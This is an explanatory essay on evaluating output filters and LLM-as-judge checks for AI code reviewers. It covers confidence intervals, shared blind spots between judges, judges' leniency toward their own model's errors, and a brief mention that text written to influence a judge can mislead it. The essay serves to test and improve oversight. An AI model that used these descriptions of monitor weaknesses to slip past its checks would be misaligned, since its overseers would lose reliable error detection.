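Suppose a filter catches 27 of the 32 bad comments in HalluJudge's sample, or 84 percent. (The real count is unpublished and probably lower.) Another 32 bad comments from the same source would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true catch rates are compatible with the result. If p is the observed rate, n the number of bad candidates and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the ends of the interval are

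(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 27 out of 32, this gives a range of 68 to 93 percent, so the filter could be letting through anywhere from about one in 14 bad comments to nearly one in three. The table shows how slowly the range narrows as the sample grows. The last column assumes that 22 percent of candidates are bad.

| Bad candidates | Caught | 95 percent interval | Candidates to label |
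|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 20 (62.5%) | 45–77% | 143 |
| 32 | 27 (84%) | 68–93% | 143 |
| 100 | 84 (84%) | 76–90% | about 450 |
| 320 | 270 (84%) | 80–88% | 1,430 |

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report a margin of error of 10 percentage points for their HalluJudge sample of 97 pull requests. That is correct for a share of all pull requests, but the catch rate depends only on the 32 bad comments. The loss rate is more precise because it depends on the 111 good ones. If the filter wrongly removed 11 of them, the confidence interval would be 6 to 17 percent. Comments on the same pull request tend to resemble one another, so all these ranges are slightly too narrow.

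Builders can find more bad candidates for the same effort by sampling withheld and displayed candidates separately, but they must then weight the results. Say a filter withholds 2,000 of 10,000 candidates and displays the rest. People label 200 from each group and find 150 bad ones among the withheld candidates and 16 among the displayed ones. Scaling each sample up to its full group gives an estimated 1,500 bad candidates withheld and 640 displayed, so the filter caught about 70 percent of them (1,500 of 2,140). Without weighting, the catch rate would wrongly come out as 90 percent (150 of 166).

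Most of the uncertainty in that figure comes from the 16. The true share of bad outputs among the displayed ones could be from 5 to 13 percent, and that range alone puts the catch rate between 60 and 79 percent. If there is time to label a few hundred more candidates, they should come from the displayed group.

Comparing two filters is easier if both judge the same candidates, because only the bad candidates they disagree on matter. If filter A catches five that B misses, and B catches two that A misses, A's lead could easily be chance, because a fair coin tossed seven times lands the same way at least five times in 45 percent of trials.

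### Using a model as the labeller

Labelling 1,430 candidates twice at five minutes each takes about 240 hours, so many teams have an LLM do most of it. The LLM's mistakes then distort the result, but a builder can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that starts from a smaller set of outputs that both people and the LLM have labelled.

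 The builder uses that set to measure q₁, the share of good outputs the model labels good, and q₀, the share of bad outputs it labels bad. If the model labels a share m of the full sample good, the corrected share is

(m + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

For example, if a model correctly labels 95 percent of good comments and 70 percent of bad ones, and it labels 60 percent of a tool's comments good, the corrected figure is 0.30/0.65, or 46 percent. The margin of error should reflect the size of both samples, since q₁ and q₀ are also estimates.

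*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected figure becomes unstable when q₁ + q₀ − 1 is small, meaning the model is little better than guessing. It also warns that measuring q₁ and q₀ once and applying them to two different systems can make the worse one look better. A comparison of filtered and unfiltered outputs can go wrong in this way. Bad outputs that get past one judge model are likely to be convincing, and the labelling model may miss them too. If so, q₀ is lower for the filtered outputs, and using the same correction for both makes the filter look better than it is. People therefore need to label some filtered and some unfiltered outputs.

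### A silent run against users' ratings

Before a filter withholds anything, it can run on live traffic without changing what users see, recording whether it would keep or withhold each output. The builder learns how often the filter would act on real inputs, and can compare users' reactions to the outputs the filter would have kept with their reactions to those it would have withheld.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues made this comparison for HalluJudge after the fact. Programmers at Atlassian can give comments from its AI reviewer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of 2,000 comments from a three-month period, 557 had a rating, and 370 of those (66 percent) got a thumbs-up. The table shows what four of the eight prompt-model combinations would have done. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages.

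| Judge | Liked comments lost | Disliked comments removed | Share liked among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 of 370 | 0 of 187 | 66% |
| Tree of thoughts, Gemini 3 | 130 (35%) | 69 (37%) | 67% |
| Direct, Gemini 3 | 130 (35%) | 79 (42%) | 69% |
| Multi-step, GPT-5.1 | 159 (43%) | 97 (52%) | 70% |
| Tree of thoughts, GPT-5.1 | 170 (46%) | 109 (58%) | 72% |

Across all eight, 67 to 72 percent of the kept comments were liked, and the filter would have removed 35 to 47 percent of the liked ones. Tree of thoughts with Gemini 3, which did best on the labelled sample, would have removed liked and disliked comments at almost the same rate, so withholding comments at random would have done about as well. The same prompt with GPT-5.1 was best at separating liked from disliked comments, but it would be worth using only if a disliked comment did at least 1.6 times as much harm as a liked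 one did good.

The paper calls the judge well aligned with developers' preferences, but the judge's best score, 0.67, is lower than the 0.80 that a filter would get by withholding nothing. The score combines the share of kept comments that people liked with the share of liked comments that the judge kept, apparently as a harmonic mean.

These results are weak evidence about whether HalluJudge detects false comments, because people don't rate comments only on truth. One Atlassian engineer said a comment was incorrect but a good suggestion, and that it had pointed to something worth explaining in the code. Others dislike accurate but trivial comments, which HalluJudge isn't meant to catch. The rated comments had also reached users, so they had presumably passed whatever checks Atlassian was running, which may already have removed the errors that were easiest to catch.

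The results still give a builder reason to delay launching such a filter until somebody has read a sample of the 130 to 170 liked comments it would withhold. If most are false but persuasive, the filter is working as intended. If most are accurate remarks about code outside the diff, the definition of a hallucination is too strict for this product.

### Removing one check at a time

When a filter has several checks, switching off each in turn shows what that check adds to the others. Atlassian did this with the factual judge and the usefulness classifier in its RovoDev code reviewer. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues ran the reviewer on 2,068 past code changes that had 2,894 human comments. They counted an AI comment as matching a human one if the two were in the same file, within ten lines of each other, and rated by an LLM as highly similar in meaning. They repeated the test five times.

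The usefulness classifier raised the share of AI comments in the right place by 20 percentage points, and the share that also matched in meaning by 15 points. The factual judge, a prompted GPT-4o-mini, made hardly any difference. The paper recommends prioritizing checks like the classifier, which is also cheaper to run.

The test doesn't fully support that advice, because it measured whether AI comments were similar to human ones, not whether they were true. A correct warning about a bug that the human reviewer missed counts as a mismatch, and so does the false SQL injection warning. Suppose 20 of 100 AI comments match human ones and 10 of the other 80 are false. A perfect factual check would remove all 10, but the share of matching comments would rise from 20 to about 22 percent.

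The classifier had an advantage on this test because Atlassian trained it to pick comments that programmers act on, and reviewers probably write mostly about things they expect colleagues to act on. The classifier may also reject most of the false comments that the judge would catch, in which case switching off the judge changes little, even if the judge is accurate. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini might have caught more.

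It is also hard to tell how large the classifier's effect was. The paper reports a 15-point gain from it, but says elsewhere that about 4 percent of comments match human ones after both checks. The two figures must use different bases, which the paper doesn't explain. The LLM that rated similarity had been tested on only 47 comments, where its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with people's.

Atlassian could test the factual judge by having people label 100 of the candidates that only it removes. If 80 are false, the judge is useful however the similarity score changes, but if only 20 are false, Atlassian could drop it.

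### Comparing users with and without the filter

Labels show whether the filter removes the right candidates, but not whether users are better off. To measure that, the builder needs to randomly assign users to a version with or without the filter. Assigning whole teams or people is better than assigning single pull requests, because a programmer who learns to ignore the tool after noisy comments on unfiltered pull requests will ignore its comments on filtered ones too.

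At Atlassian, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues compared 43,633 pull requests that received RovoDev comments with 42,981 that did not. Those with comments took a median of 14.35 hours from opening to completion, compared with 20.73 for those without, and had an average of 2.87 human comments, compared with 4.45. But the tool determined which pull requests got comments, so the two groups may also have differed in size, language or urgency.

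A second analysis followed weekly figures for a year before the launch and 24 weeks after it. It also found shorter times and fewer human comments, though any other change at Atlassian around the launch could have contributed. Fewer human comments may mean that the tool saved reviewers work, or that they read the code less carefully. Neither analysis measures the filter's effect, since no group used the tool without the filter.

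Atlassian used randomized comparisons internally to choose the classifier's threshold, and Roy Choudhary and colleagues used them at Uber to test fixes while introducing the tool to one team at a time, but neither reports the results. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the resolution rate from 40 to 45 percent, a team needs about 1,500 comments in each group, and more if several come from the same pull request.

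The comparison should measure both the number and the share of useful outputs, because a strict filter can raise the resolution rate while reducing the number of fixes. Atlassian says its classifier raised the rate while the tool continued to comment about as widely as before.

Some metrics give a perfect score to a filter that withholds everything. *The Verification Stack*, by Wang and Smith, describes how the company OpenHands measures its AI code reviewer. OpenHands defines precision as the share of the reviewer's suggestions that appear in the merged code, and counts a pull request with no suggestions as perfect. It defines recall as the share of adopted suggestions that came from the AI rather than people. Recall can rise just because the AI comments first and makes the easy points, and the AI has already commented in 85 percent of the cases where people review at OpenHands.

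### What a changed line proves

Most companies report what programmers did after a comment. At Atlassian, programmers changed code after 38.7 percent of AI comments, nearly as often as after human ones (44.45 percent). Both resolution rates cover less than a week in July 2025, and neither shows whether the comments were correct or caused the changes.

Atlassian's labels record only that a commented line changed, not why. Sun, Kuang and colleagues hand-labelled 150 comments on files that someone had changed after the review. Programmers had addressed at least one of the reviewer's points in 80 percent of the human comments, 36 percent of the AI comments on specific lines, and 26 percent of the AI comments on whole files. A change to a file is weaker evidence that someone acted on a comment than a change to the commented line, and the AI tools were early ones. But if the same pattern holds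 for lines, Atlassian's measure overstates how often programmers act on AI comments more than it does for human comments, and the real gap is wider than six points.

Alenezi uses invented histories of small programs to show how a line-based measure fails. In one, a reviewer points out that a function accepts negative quantities when it should accept only positive ones. The programmer first reformats the line, which makes the comment outdated without fixing anything. The next version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A later version moves the check to another function and correctly rejects zero too, but a change to that function then makes it accept zero again. Across 441 such histories, the line-based measure counted the problem as solved in 73 percent of the versions where it was still present. It also missed 41 real fixes that left the commented line unchanged.

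Alenezi chose the mix of histories, so the 73 percent is not an estimate for real projects. The study's remedy, which is more useful, was to write three tests using only the reviewer's comment, not the later code. This cut false resolutions to 13 percent, while a single test of the reviewer's example left 36 percent. Such tests work only for comments about what a program does.

Uber instead runs its reviewer five more times on the final version of the code, and counts a comment as addressed if no run produces a similar one. By this measure, programmers address 65 percent of the tool's comments. Roy Choudhary and colleagues chose five runs because a single run might miss a problem that is still there.

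This method can wrongly count a false comment as addressed if the model makes it only occasionally. If a hallucination has a 20 percent chance of appearing in any run, the chance that five runs all omit it is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so about a third of such comments would count as addressed even if nobody changed the code. Uber could measure this error by running the reviewer five more times on the original code and counting how many comments don't reappear in any of those runs.

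Uber compares the 65 percent with 51 percent for human reviewers and concludes that the tool does significantly better, but the figures don't show which reviewer is better because they were measured differently. The human figure comes from internal audits and counts only comments that the author both considered a bug and fixed in the same change. The AI comments had to pass only a single, looser test.

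Human reviewers also comment for reasons other than requesting changes. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31 percent of people's comments on human-written code are attempts to understand it, often questions, and an answer may satisfy the reviewer without any edit. To compare human and AI comments fairly, the study looks only at those that propose exact replacement code. It counts a suggestion as adopted if the line changed, the new code is closer to the suggestion than the old code was, nobody reversed the change, and the pull request was merged. By that standard, programmers adopted 16.6 percent of 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5 percent of 25,673 human ones. This measure misses cases where the programmer fixed the problem another way.

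| Setting | What counts | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | Commented lines change in the next commit and the issue is resolved | 38.7% | 44.45% |
| Uber | AI: five re-runs don't repeat the comment. Human: author calls it a bug and fixes it | 65% | 51% |
| OpenAI | Author changes the code after the comment | 52.7% | not given |
| Four free tools on GitHub | An LLM finds that the merged code deals with at least one point | 0.9–19.2% | 60% |
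| Public projects, exact suggestions only | Merged code moves closer to the suggestion | 16.6% | 56.5% |

The AI scores best where companies measure their own tools and worst where outside researchers use stricter definitions. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since the companies' tools have filters tuned to their own engineers and the free tools were cruder. The table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the tools and how much from the way they were measured.

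A low resolution rate is no easier to interpret than a high one, because programmers also leave correct comments unresolved. Zhao writes that programmers resolved 52 percent of the bugs reported by an early version of Cursor's reviewer, "indicating the rest were false positives", but some of the unresolved bugs may have been real.

Software agents weaken these measures further. Kleene can apply its own repairs, so a recorded fix may not reflect any person's opinion of the comment. One fix can also count toward several comments. Asada and colleagues looked at 190 comments that were based on Kleene's stored rules and had a recorded code change. Of these, 58 shared a line with another reviewer's comment that was also credited with a change. At OpenAI, programmers often make the changes with help from Codex, the company's coding agent. Trębacz and colleagues report a change after 46 percent of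 comments on code that Codex wrote, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written code.

A builder can measure how much comments influence programmers by withholding a random few that passed the filter. If programmers change 25 percent of the lines whose comments were withheld and 39 percent of the lines with visible comments, the comments account for about 14 percentage points. None of these companies gives such a baseline. Even with a baseline, the result would reflect the combined effect of the generator, the filter and the display. Isolating the filter's effect requires comparing versions of the product that differ only in the filter.

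### Drift and continuing audits

A filter that worked at launch can get worse without anyone changing it. Atlassian trained its first classifier on about 10,000 comments from a limited set of repositories. When the company extended the reviewer to all its repositories, the resolution rate fell from about 40 to 33 percent. It retrained the classifier on about 53,000 comments from the wider set, and the rate returned to about 40 percent.

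The recovery suggests that the classifier was at fault, though programmers on the new repositories might also have been less inclined to act on any comment. The rate for human comments on the same repositories would have helped settle this. If that rate was also lower, something other than the filter caused part of the fall.

The rate held steady when Atlassian replaced the generator. That is a good sign about the comments users saw, but the classifier may have started discarding more good ones.

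To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drift from 40 to 33 percent, a team needs about 740 comments from before the change and 740 from after it. A tool like Atlassian's, which writes over 40,000 comments a month, collects that many in a day. A tool that posts 100 comments a week needs more than seven weeks, so its builder should also rerun a fixed set of labelled examples after every change of model, prompt or audience.

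Uber keeps such a set and tests later versions of its tool on code where earlier versions made unpopular comments. Trębacz and colleagues point out that their fixed set contains only problems that people had already identified. If the reviewer finds something new, the test can't show whether the finding is right, so a person has to check it.

Rejected outputs generate no clicks, ratings or edits, so reviewers can label 50 randomly chosen rejections a week to estimate how many were good. If ten of the 50 are good, the true share among all rejections could be anywhere from 11 to 33 percent. After four weeks at the same rate, the range narrows to between 15 and 26 percent. Rare but serious categories, such as security warnings, need extra samples because a random 50 may include none.

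## How the second check fails and how to notice

An audit can show that a filter misses more than it should without showing why. The cause matters because each failure needs a different remedy. For instance, replacing a judge that is lenient towards its own answers won't fix feedback that leaves out every rejected output.

### Errors that two checks share

Suppose a product runs two checks on every candidate and withholds anything that either one rejects. Each check catches 80 percent of bad candidates. If their misses are independent, both miss the same bad candidate 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they have identical blind spots, the second check adds nothing, and 20 percent of bad candidates get through. In general, the share that gets past both is

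0.04 + 0.16ρ

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same ones).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

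Later studies tested models as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

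n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1 percent. With independent judges, the error rate would have been about 0.02 percent. The correct answers came from a vote of 100 people, and some pairs are ambiguous, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But even on pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

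Newer judge models make fewer errors, but their errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

Those three judges come from different companies, so choosing another company's model for the check doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models were right 66 percent of the time. If such a model could veto outputs, it would remove many good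 ones.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a more hopeful result in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They asked language models to judge whether research reports and coding sessions met specific written requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16 percent on the reports and 21 percent on the coding. If overlap means the errors two models share divided by all errors either made, these figures are still roughly three times what chance would produce, given the models' accuracy.

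These judges differed partly in strictness. On coding, GPT-5.4 often rejected work that met the requirement, while the other two were more likely to accept work that didn't. One judge can't wrongly reject an output that another wrongly accepts, so this difference lowers the overlap between their errors without showing that they miss different bad outputs.

The table shows the formula's result for each correlation, assuming two checks that each catch 80 percent of bad outputs. It is only a rough guide, because the studies measured all errors, including wrong rejections, and the small open models would catch far less than 80 percent.

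| Source of the correlation | ρ | Bad candidates that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 0 | 4% |
| Leading model and small open model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 5% |
| Three leading judges, specific requirements (Peng and colleagues) | about 0.2, estimated | about 8% |
| Nine judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 10% |
| Three leading judges, choosing between responses (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 13% |
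| Identical blind spots | 1 | 20% |

A second check is useful even if 13 percent of bad outputs pass both checks, since 20 percent would pass one check alone. Asking the same judge again helps less. Peng and colleagues found that three to five votes by one judge removed most of its random variation, but more votes couldn't correct the mistakes it made consistently.

Votes by several models have given mixed results. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that, on all seven of its tests, agreement among different models picked correct answers better than a single model judging its own answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, and the best single model 90.5 percent. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A group may therefore beat a model that judges its own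 answers and still do worse than the best model available.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so much of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Claude planted the errors on instruction, so they may not resemble the mistakes it makes unknowingly, which a second Claude would be most likely to share.

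A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. Song used keywords to sort 1,995 false alarms from the outside reviewers. Of these, 136 flagged a real feature or tool as nonexistent, apparently because it wasn't in the reviewer's training data.

To find shared errors, a builder can run both checks on every candidate in a labelled sample, including those the first check rejects, and count the bad ones that pass both. If each check misses 20 of 100 bad candidates and their errors are independent, about four should pass both. Thirteen passing both would be clear evidence of shared blind spots. With only 32 bad candidates and the same miss rates, about one should pass both, and two or three could be chance.

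### Leniency towards a model's own work

A judge from the same model as the generator may accept an error for the same reason the generator made it. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this in six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh session, without being told which model had written them. The odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, even after the researchers adjusted for some judges being more permissive and some models' errors being more convincing. A judge that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70 to 90 percent of its own comparable errors.

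Neither starting a fresh session nor hiding who wrote the answer eliminated the leniency. Having the model solve the question again without seeing the first answer didn't help much either, because it repeated the error or made a compatible one 79 percent of the time.

Song's test also found little benefit from a fresh session. Claude's reviews had an F1 score of 28.6 percent in a fresh session and 27.1 percent in the conversation where it had written the text, a difference that could be chance. A second review in that same conversation scored 21.7 percent. Sourcery's generator defended every comment it had made, which is another reason not to continue the original conversation.

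Much of the other research asks judges to rank or score answers rather than accept or reject them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, and every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. The quality of the answer can't explain this gap, because both rankings are of the same answer. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names would not have helped.

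It is less clear whether judges favour their own outputs because they recognise them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias was stronger when the judge correctly identified an output as its own. But recognition may not be the cause, since the most recognisable outputs are probably also the most typical of the model's style. Kim and colleagues' study of correlated errors found that judges also overrated other models from their own company, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites similar findings for models of the same family.

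Some of the reported bias of judges toward their own answers may not be real. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge often gets a question wrong because the question is hard, and will then be unsure how to judge any answer to it. Its control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, and only a preference that disappears after this change counts as favouritism. The paper found limited evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces the bias.

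Using a different model as the checker helps, at least among open models. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 of them on mathematics, logic and factual questions. Filtering improved accuracy least when a model checked its own answers and most when the checker came from another family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers the more their own solutions resembled the generator's. A builder choosing a checker should therefore compare the two models' outputs rather than rely on the models coming from different companies.

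A same-model check can still work if it adds information. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including comparing multiple attempts at the task, looking up the source for one disputed claim, and using checklists drawn from earlier failures. Jin and colleagues' remedy applies the same idea to images. Suppose the answer is "fluid around the left lung" and a second attempt says the right lung. A fresh session then gets only the image and a question about which side has fluid, and its answer decides whether the original stands. In a trial, this check caught 24 percent of the wrong answers the judge had accepted and overturned 12 percent of the correct ones.

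A builder can test whether a judge is lenient towards its own model by giving two judges the same known errors from two generators. Suppose judge A and generator A are the same model, and judge A passes 40 percent of generator A's errors and 20 percent of generator B's. If judge B passes the same percentages, generator A's errors are probably just harder to spot. If judge B passes 20 percent of both, judge A is probably lenient towards its own model.

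### Harder errors from better generators

A better generator makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17 percent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Part of this drop may come from Qwen2.5-72B being more lenient toward another Qwen model, but nearly every checker showed the same pattern.

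Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious arithmetic mistakes, whereas a strong model may overlook one case at the start and then reason correctly from there, so the checker finds no errors in the later steps. The table applies the two catch rates to 1,000 hypothetical candidates. It assumes that the filter wrongly removes 5 percent of the weak model's good answers and 2 percent of the strong model's, because checkers in the study were better at recognising a strong model's correct answers.

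| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Bad candidates | 300 | 60 |
| Bad candidates removed | 204 | 10 |
| Bad candidates shown | 96 | 50 |
| Good candidates removed | 35 | 19 |

Users are better off with the strong generator, but the filter adds little. It removes nearly two good answers for every bad one, so it is worth keeping only if a bad answer harms users about twice as much as a good one helps them. ByteDance's filter also caught a smaller share of errors when its generator improved.

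Upgrading the checker too may not restore the catch rate. Zhou and colleagues found that when the generator was strong, GPT-4o was only slightly more useful as a checker than a 7-billion-parameter model, and neither improved accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were better at checking answers from other model families but gained little from checking their own. One likely reason is that stronger models already check their answers as they write them. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's answers, compared with 1 to 2 percent of answers from older families.

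These were mostly open models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates won't apply to current ones. Peng and colleagues' leading judges had a balanced accuracy of 85 to 95 percent on specific requirements, so a filter can still catch many errors. Stronger models reduce the need for a general "is this right?" check more than the need for checks that bring in outside evidence. For example, a registry look-up rejects an invented package name however convincing the surrounding sentence is. Lu and colleagues also found that checking improved accuracy more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where the checker needs to know the same facts as the generator.

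(Text written to influence a judge model can also mislead it, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that any LLM judge fails once a generator has had enough training against it.)

The filter will usually reject a smaller share of candidates after the generator is upgraded. This may mean that the generator makes fewer errors, or that the filter no longer recognises them. Drift in a hosted judge can also change the rejection rate. So can rewording the judge's prompt, as Kim and colleagues found in their HALLMARK test of citation checkers. The builder can't use old labelled examples to tell whether the filter is missing errors, because those examples contain the previous generator's errors. People have to label new outputs, especially ones that passed.

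Noticing the check's failures gets harder as errors become rarer. According to *The Verification Tax* (2026), an audit can detect errors only if the sample size multiplied by the error rate exceeds about 1. If 1 percent of displayed outputs are bad, a random sample of 100 will contain no bad outputs 37 percent of the time. Finding about 30 bad outputs to study would require labeling 3,000 outputs.

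### Feedback only on what users see

Users can rate only the outputs that the filter lets through. Roy Choudhary and colleagues describe how Uber's filter suppresses unpopular categories of comments. Once a category is suppressed, it receives no more ratings. If a new generator starts writing excellent comments in that category, the filter will keep removing them because of the old ratings.

Retraining a classifier on user reactions doesn't correct this kind of mistake. If the classifier wrongly withholds warnings about time zones, programmers never see them, so the next round of training data contains no examples of programmers acting on them.

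The remedy is to show users a small random share of the rejected outputs. For example, if a filter rejects 2,000 comments a week, the product could display 2 percent of them, or 40, without marking them. If programmers act on 12 of those, they would have acted on an estimated 600 of the 2,000. One week gives only a rough figure, with a 95 percent interval of about 360 to 910. After ten weeks at the same rate, the interval narrows to roughly 510 to 690 a week.

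When the builder retrains the classifier, each of these comments should count 50 times, because it stands for 50 rejected ones. Without this weighting, comments that passed the old filter would still dominate the training data. The builder can show more comments from a rare category if each counts for less. The selection must include comments with very low scores, because showing only those just below the threshold would not reveal good comments that the filter scored far too low.

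In this example, nobody acts on 28 of the 40 extra comments each week. That is a small number for a tool that posts thousands. Showing users rejected outputs is unacceptable for drug doses, because a single wrong one could injure a patient, and for legal advice that a client may follow without asking anyone else. In those cases, specialists should judge the rejected outputs privately. They can tell whether an output was correct, but not whether users would have found it helpful, so the filter will still learn less about usefulness than about correctness.

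Developers can get some evidence about withheld outputs without showing them to anyone. The filter probably made a mistake if a human reviewer independently makes a comment it suppressed, or if programmers later fix a bug on a line where it withheld a warning about that bug. Both methods miss good comments that no person thought of, which may be the most valuable ones.

### Users who stop checking

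A filter can also make people read less carefully. If an answer is labeled as checked, a user may skip the checking they would otherwise have done. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated aid.

Users can cancel out the benefit of the filter by checking less. Suppose doctors notice 60 percent of the errors in an assistant's answers, so 40 percent slip past them. A filter that catches 40 percent of errors, about the rate of the cardiology check, leaves 60 percent for the doctors to find. If they still notice 60 percent of those, 24 percent of the original errors slip through (0.60 × 0.40). If they stop checking altogether, all 60 percent do, which is worse than having no filter. The filter reduces the errors that slip through only if doctors notice more than a third of those it leaves. Even careful doctors might fall below that, because the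 errors that get past a filter are often the most plausible ones.

In 2020, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false news headlines led readers to rate the unmarked false ones as more accurate. A filter that marks doubtful claims could have the same effect on unmarked claims, but headlines differ from advice that a professional has to act on, so builders should test for the effect with their own users.

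One test is to add a few known errors to the outputs, show the same outputs to all users, and tell a random half that the outputs have been screened. The builder then compares how many of the errors each half reports. In a medical or legal product, this test belongs in a training exercise with invented cases, where nobody can act on the errors.

In normal use, a warning sign is that users open fewer source links and report fewer mistakes while audits find as many errors as before. Atlassian's reviewers wrote fewer comments on code its AI had reviewed, and an audit of the merged code could show whether they were reading less carefully. A precise label such as "Checked against our refund policy" may also help, because it shows customers what the filter checked, whereas "verified" suggests that nothing is left to check.
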